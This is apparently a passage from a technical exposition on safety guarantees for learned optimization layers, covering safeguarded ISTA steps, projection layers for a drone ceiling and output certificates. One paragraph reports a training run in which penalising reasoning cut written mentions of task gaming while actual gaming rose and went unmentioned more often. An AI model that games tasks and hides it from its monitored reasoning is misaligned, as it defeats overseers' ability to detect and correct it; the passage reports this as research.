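| $W_1$ and the threshold, with $W_2=I-W_1A$ | The estimate changes only through the residual $y-Ax$ and the threshold | Lasso solutions are fixed points |
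| $W_1$, $W_2$ and the threshold | The output is a soft-thresholded linear function of the data and the estimate | The estimate changes only through the residual and the threshold |

The last row describes a free LISTA layer, which doesn't take the dictionary $A$ as an input. Whether the layer solves the Lasso for a particular dictionary therefore depends on its weights. Its form alone can't guarantee this, so someone has to check the weights or secure the property another way.

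### Making a property hold for all weights

One can write the parameters so that no value of them breaks the property. To keep ISTA's step size $\eta$ within its limit of $1/L$, for example, a designer can train a number $w$ and set

$$\eta=\frac{1}{L\,(1+e^{-w})},$$

which lies between 0 and $1/L$ for every $w$. With the threshold set to $\lambda\eta$, the Lasso objective then never rises from one layer to the next, on any input, however badly training goes.

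Learned proximal networks and equilibrium models with a guaranteed fixed point follow the same approach. *ENFORCE* (2025), a paper on networks that must satisfy given equations, lists other examples, including networks with a built-in limit on how fast the output can change and networks with built-in stability.

The designer has to know a sufficient condition for the guarantee in advance, and such conditions are often stricter than necessary. *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) reports that training produced step sizes well above the range in which the classical proofs guarantee convergence. The formula for $\eta$ above would exclude those step sizes and lose much of the gain in speed.

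### Checking each step while the network runs

Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, let training choose any step but test each one before using it. Their method needs a classical step $T$ whose fixed points are exactly the solutions, such as an ISTA step for the Lasso. The residual $\|x-T(x)\|$ is then zero only at a solution, and one can compute it without knowing the solution. At iteration $k$ the learned layer proposes a point $y_k$, and the method takes

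$$x_{k+1}=\begin{cases}y_k&\text{if }\ \|y_k-T(y_k)\|\le\alpha\mu_k,\\[2pt]T(x_k)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant below 1 (0.99 in the experiments), and $\mu_k$ is a reference value that starts at the initial residual and falls as the residuals fall. For example, $\mu_k$ can be the latest residual that was small enough, or an average of several.

Heaton and colleagues prove, without assuming anything about the learned layer, that the distance from $x_k$ to the set of solutions goes to zero. They do assume that a solution exists, that $T$ is an averaged operator (a weighted average of the identity map and a map that never moves two points further apart), and that the residual doesn't approach zero as the estimate goes to infinity.

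This works however many learned steps the method accepts. If it accepts finitely many, then after the last one it runs only the classical algorithm, which converges from any starting point. If it accepts infinitely many, the reference value goes to zero, and so do the residuals of the accepted points. The classical steps in between can't raise the residual, because $T$ never moves two points further apart.

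One of the earlier two-layer networks shows how the check prevents drift. With input 1, the classical step is $T(z)=0.5z+0.5$, so the residual is half the distance to the answer, 1. The network $(0.585,\,0.585,\,0.657)$ passes the check at both layers and reaches 1. Repeating its second layer then gives 1.24, but the check rejects this value and the estimate stays at 1. Without the check, further repeats would move the estimate toward 1.585.

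The network $(-1,\,2,\,3)$ would reach the exact answer without the check, but it does worse with it. Its first proposal is $-1$, which doubles the residual, so the method takes the classical step to 0.5 instead. The second layer then proposes 4, which also fails the check, and the output is 0.75.

Heaton and colleagues note that a learned algorithm that gets worse for a couple of iterations can end up with a better final answer, so they let the reference value trail behind the current residual. The residual can then rise slightly between iterations, but under all their rules for $\mu_k$, no accepted step can have a larger residual than the starting point.

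In their experiments, the classical step often served only as an occasional backup. They trained ALISTA on signals with about 10% nonzero coefficients, then tested it on signals with about 20%, whose nonzero coefficients were also larger. ALISTA alone diverged, while the checked version converged and used the classical step only at iterations 2, 7 and 12. A LISTA network trained to remove Gaussian noise from photographs used the classical step more often when tested on images with 70% of their pixels corrupted by black and white specks. For a least-squares problem with non-negative coefficients, the check never rejected a step, even on data unlike the training data.

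Each check requires one evaluation of $T$, which for the Lasso takes about as much work as a learned step. *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* describes a version that needs less computation. The first time the objective rises sharply, the method switches to the classical step size for the rest of the run, so at most one iteration has to compute two updates. *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (2022) proves convergence for another check, on smooth and strictly convex losses. Another option, mentioned in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024), is to avoid checks by keeping the learned updates close to updates known to converge.

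The convergence theorem would hold even if the learned layer proposed random points, because the classical steps would still make the method converge. It is therefore a reason to trust the final output, but not evidence of what the network has learned. The theorem also ties the method to the objective behind $T$, even when the network has learned a more accurate answer. In the two-column Lasso example, suppose a network has learned to return the true coefficients, $(1,\,0)$. An ISTA step moves this point to $(0.9,\,0)$, so its residual is 0.1. The check accepts the point at first but rejects it once the reference value has fallen to 0.1. The classical steps then move the estimate away from the true coefficients to the Lasso solution, $(0.8,\,0)$.

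### Asking for the property during training

The remaining option is to encourage the property during training, with a penalty or a constraint. The descent constraints on LISTA do this, and their guarantees hold on average over inputs and with some probability. *HardNet++* (2026), a paper on enforcing constraints on a network's output, points out that penalties during training do not guarantee that the trained network will satisfy the constraints.

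*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) adds that a penalty can change the problem. For instance, minimizing $-x$ subject to $x\le1$ has the solution $x=1$. Replacing the limit with a penalty of 0.5 per unit of excess leaves no solution, because each unit of $x$ beyond 1 lowers $-x$ by 1 and raises the penalty by only 0.5.

Training can also suppress the visible sign of a behaviour without reducing the behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty affected the model's written reasoning. Words about gaming the task became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of gaming in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of such gaming that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

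### A layer that keeps a drone below a ceiling

The safety property people want most is often a limit on what the system does. A projection layer can enforce such a limit whatever the weights are, by replacing the network's output with the nearest permitted action.

Suppose a drone at height $p$ chooses how far to climb in the next step, and the ceiling is at 3 metres. The layer permits any climb $u$ with

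$$u\le0.5\,(3-p).$$

A layer can keep a drone below a 3-metre ceiling by limiting each climb to half the remaining gap. At 2.9 metres, it reduces a climb of 0.2 metres to 0.05. A drone that starts below the ceiling therefore stays below it, whatever the network outputs.

A real drone has momentum, so it can be below the ceiling and still be unable to stop in time. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by always keeping the drone in states from which it can recover. They construct a small region of states near level flight in which a simple controller is provably safe. They then train a backup policy to bring the drone into this region as quickly as possible without touching the ceiling. A state counts as recoverable if the backup policy can do this within a fixed time.

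At every decision, the layer simulates the backup policy from the current state and computes how a candidate action would change the safety margin along the simulated path. Each point on the path gives one linear inequality for the action. If $K(x)$ is the set of actions that satisfy all of them in state $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the network's proposal, the layer outputs

$$\arg\min_{u\in K(x)}\|u-\pi(x)\|^2 .$$

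In a recoverable state, the set $K(x)$ always contains the backup policy's action, so it is never empty. By the main theorem, a system that starts in a recoverable state never breaks its limits, whatever the weights of the network $\pi$. The backup policy is also trained, but it needs no separate proof because the layer simulates it before using it. A poor backup policy only makes fewer states recoverable.

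Yun and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two tasks designed so that the target path breaks the limit. In one, a vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre while following a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side. In the other, a quadrotor must stay below a 3-metre ceiling while following a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 episodes after each training run.

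| Method | Safe episodes, vehicle | Safe episodes, quadrotor | Quadrotor's position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Penalty adjusted during training (SAC-Lagrangian) | 30.0% | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimization | 64.2% | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Safety filter without a backup policy (CBF-RL) | 100% | 100% | 3.71 m |
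| Switching to a backup policy (MPS) | 97.8% | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Projection layer, hand-designed backup | 100% | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Projection layer, learned backup | 100% | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty kept the vehicle safe in all 10,000 episodes but failed with the quadrotor in about one episode in a thousand, though the worst violation was only 4 millimetres. The penalty offers no guarantee, so its perfect record with the vehicle didn't ensure safety with the quadrotor. The projection layer's theorem covers both tasks.

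When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the trained quadrotor system, no episodes were safe, because the network had learned to fly with the layer in place and its weights alone did not keep the drone below the ceiling. When they trained the network without the layer and added it afterwards, every episode was safe but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. The layer therefore provides the safety, and training with it improves only performance. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

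The layer of Grontas and colleagues is more general and can follow any network whose output must satisfy convex constraints, such as linear equations and inequalities. It computes the projection with an iterative splitting algorithm that training doesn't alter. Since the algorithm stops after a fixed number of iterations, the output satisfies the equations exactly but the inequalities only to within a small error. The layer can't enforce some important constraints that aren't convex, including those that keep vehicles from colliding. *HardNet++* handles nonlinear constraints to within a chosen tolerance, under some regularity conditions.

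### When the limits are wrong

A projection layer enforces the limits its designers specify, using their model of the world. Suppose the layer's model omits an updraught that lifts the drone in the simple example by 0.1 metres per step. If the network always outputs the largest climb, the drone rises from 2.9 metres to 3.05, then to 3.125, and eventually settles at 3.2. That is 20 centimetres above the ceiling, even though every action satisfied the layer's inequality.

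Yun and colleagues state that their guarantee requires a deterministic model of the dynamics or a differentiable simulator, and they have not yet tested the method on hardware. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that the projection can correct actions in an inconsistent direction when the model does not match the actual dynamics.

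Errors in the limits themselves can be just as damaging. *Explainable AI via Learning to Optimize* (Heaton and Wu Fung, 2022) shows this with simulated trades between five cryptocurrency exchanges, each of which accepts a trade only if the value of a formula involving its reserves doesn't decrease. One method solved exactly for the most profitable trade, using reserve figures with about 0.2% noise. It predicted an average gain of 11.4, but the exchanges rejected all its trades. The most profitable trade lies at the edge of what the exchanges accept, so a small error is enough to make them reject it.

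The paper's alternative solves the same constrained problem with a learned 126-parameter risk penalty. It proposed much smaller trades with a predicted gain of 0.67, and the exchanges accepted 88% of them. Here the learned penalty made the constraints useful by keeping the trades away from limits that were slightly wrong.

Limits can also be incomplete. The quadrotor's ceiling did not stop it from flying sideways. When Yun and colleagues added two walls, they had to redesign the small safe region and retrain the policies.

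### Certificates for single outputs

A guarantee may rest on a false assumption, so it helps to test individual outputs as well. Heaton and Wu Fung attach certificates to each output. Each certificate measures one property, such as how badly a reconstructed image disagrees with the scanner's data $d$, $\|Ax-d\|/\|d\|$, and compares the value with those from the training data. The output passes if the value is typical, and gets a warning or fails if it is unusually large. In the trading example, the risk certificate failed every rejected trade that the exact method had proposed, so a trader could have known not to submit them.

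They also tested certificates on 2,000 simulated CT scans. Their own model minimizes a learned regularizer over all images that fit the data to within a set tolerance and have pixel values between 0 and 1. An output failed a certificate if its value was worse than 95% of the model's own values in training.

| Method | Image quality | Fails on pixel range | Fails on fit to the data | Fails on learned regularizer |
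|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, a generic image network | 27.32 dB | 5.75% | 96.95% | 3.20% |
| Total variation | 28.52 dB | 0% | 0% | 25.40% |
| Earlier fixed-point network | 30.46 dB | 47.15% | 0.40% | 5.05% |
| Constrained model | 31.73 dB | 0% | 0% | 5.70% |

The constrained model never failed the two tests whose properties its design enforces. Its 5.70% failure rate on the third is close to the 5% expected from how the threshold was set, so those failures need not indicate bad images. The comparison somewhat favours the constrained model, because the other models are judged against its outputs. The U-Net's result is still worrying, because almost none of its images fit the measurements as well as they should, yet they did best of all on the learned regularizer. A single certificate can therefore be very misleading.

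An image can also pass every certificate and still be wrong. The scanner in this test supplied 5,490 measurements for 16,384 pixels, so there are at least 10,894 independent ways to change the image without changing the measurements. If a network added a false spot in one of these ways, the test of fit couldn't detect it, and only the learned regularizer might.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) makes a similar point about testing a model's predictions. It describes a reliable model and a compromised one that have the same accuracy, calibration and coverage in testing but differ in accuracy once deployed. A certificate for the models' explanations distinguished them.

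### A known procedure with a learned goal

Most of the guarantees so far are that a procedure descends, converges or stays within limits. Whether we also know what the procedure optimizes depends on which parameters training can change. Shlezinger and colleagues note that step sizes and other solver settings often don't affect the solution if the solver runs until it converges, so training them doesn't change the problem being solved. Training the objective's parameters does change the problem, even if the solver remains provably correct.

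*Understanding Deep Architectures with Reasoning Layer* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies networks divided in this way. A neural network turns the input into an energy function, and an algorithm layer searches for the output with the lowest energy. In one example, a network solves Sudoku from a picture. If the neural part reads a 3 as an 8, the algorithm may correctly solve the wrong puzzle, and a proof that the algorithm converges will not reveal the mistake. The paper shows that faster and more stable algorithm layers can help the whole network learn and generalize, but they don't make the energy function easier to interpret.

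The goal is harder to inspect in the CT model than in Sudoku, where one can at least compare the digits with the picture. Heaton and Wu Fung describe the CT model's objective as prior knowledge plus terms learned from data. The constraints on pixel values and fit are easy to understand, but they learn the regularizer only through its proximal step. As in other reconstruction networks with learned modules, that step may not be the proximal step of any function. Their certificate measures how much the step changes an image, so it can identify an unusual image but can't show which image features the regularizer penalizes.

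Value iteration networks raise the same question for agents that plan. Value iteration is a classical algorithm that assigns each location a value, the total reward an agent can expect if it starts there and acts well. It repeats

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward for action $a$ in location $s$, $P$ gives the probability of each next location, and $\gamma<1$ discounts later rewards. A value iteration network performs this update on a map with a convolution, which computes weighted sums over neighbouring cells, followed by a maximum over actions. Training sets the rewards and the weights, usually so that the agent chooses good actions.

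The architecture ensures that the network repeats a local weighted sum and a maximum, but not that the resulting map contains values. Ordinary value iteration converges because the weights on $V$ are probabilities multiplied by $\gamma$, so they are never negative and add up to less than 1. Weights trained without these constraints can be negative or add up to 2, and then the map may grow without limit as the update repeats.

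Training the network to choose good actions does little to correct this. In a corridor of three cells with the goal at the right end, the true values might be 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A map with 0.2, 5 and 7 also sends the agent right, so a loss on its actions can't distinguish the two maps. Finding out whether a trained network's map still contains values would require comparing it with the output of ordinary value iteration on the same problem, using the true rewards.

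A designer could restore part of the algorithm by forcing the weights for each action to be probabilities times a fixed $\gamma$. Whatever weights training produced, the map would then contain the values that ordinary value iteration computes for some planning problem after the same number of iterations. But the network would still learn the rewards and movements in that problem, and they might not match those the designer intended.
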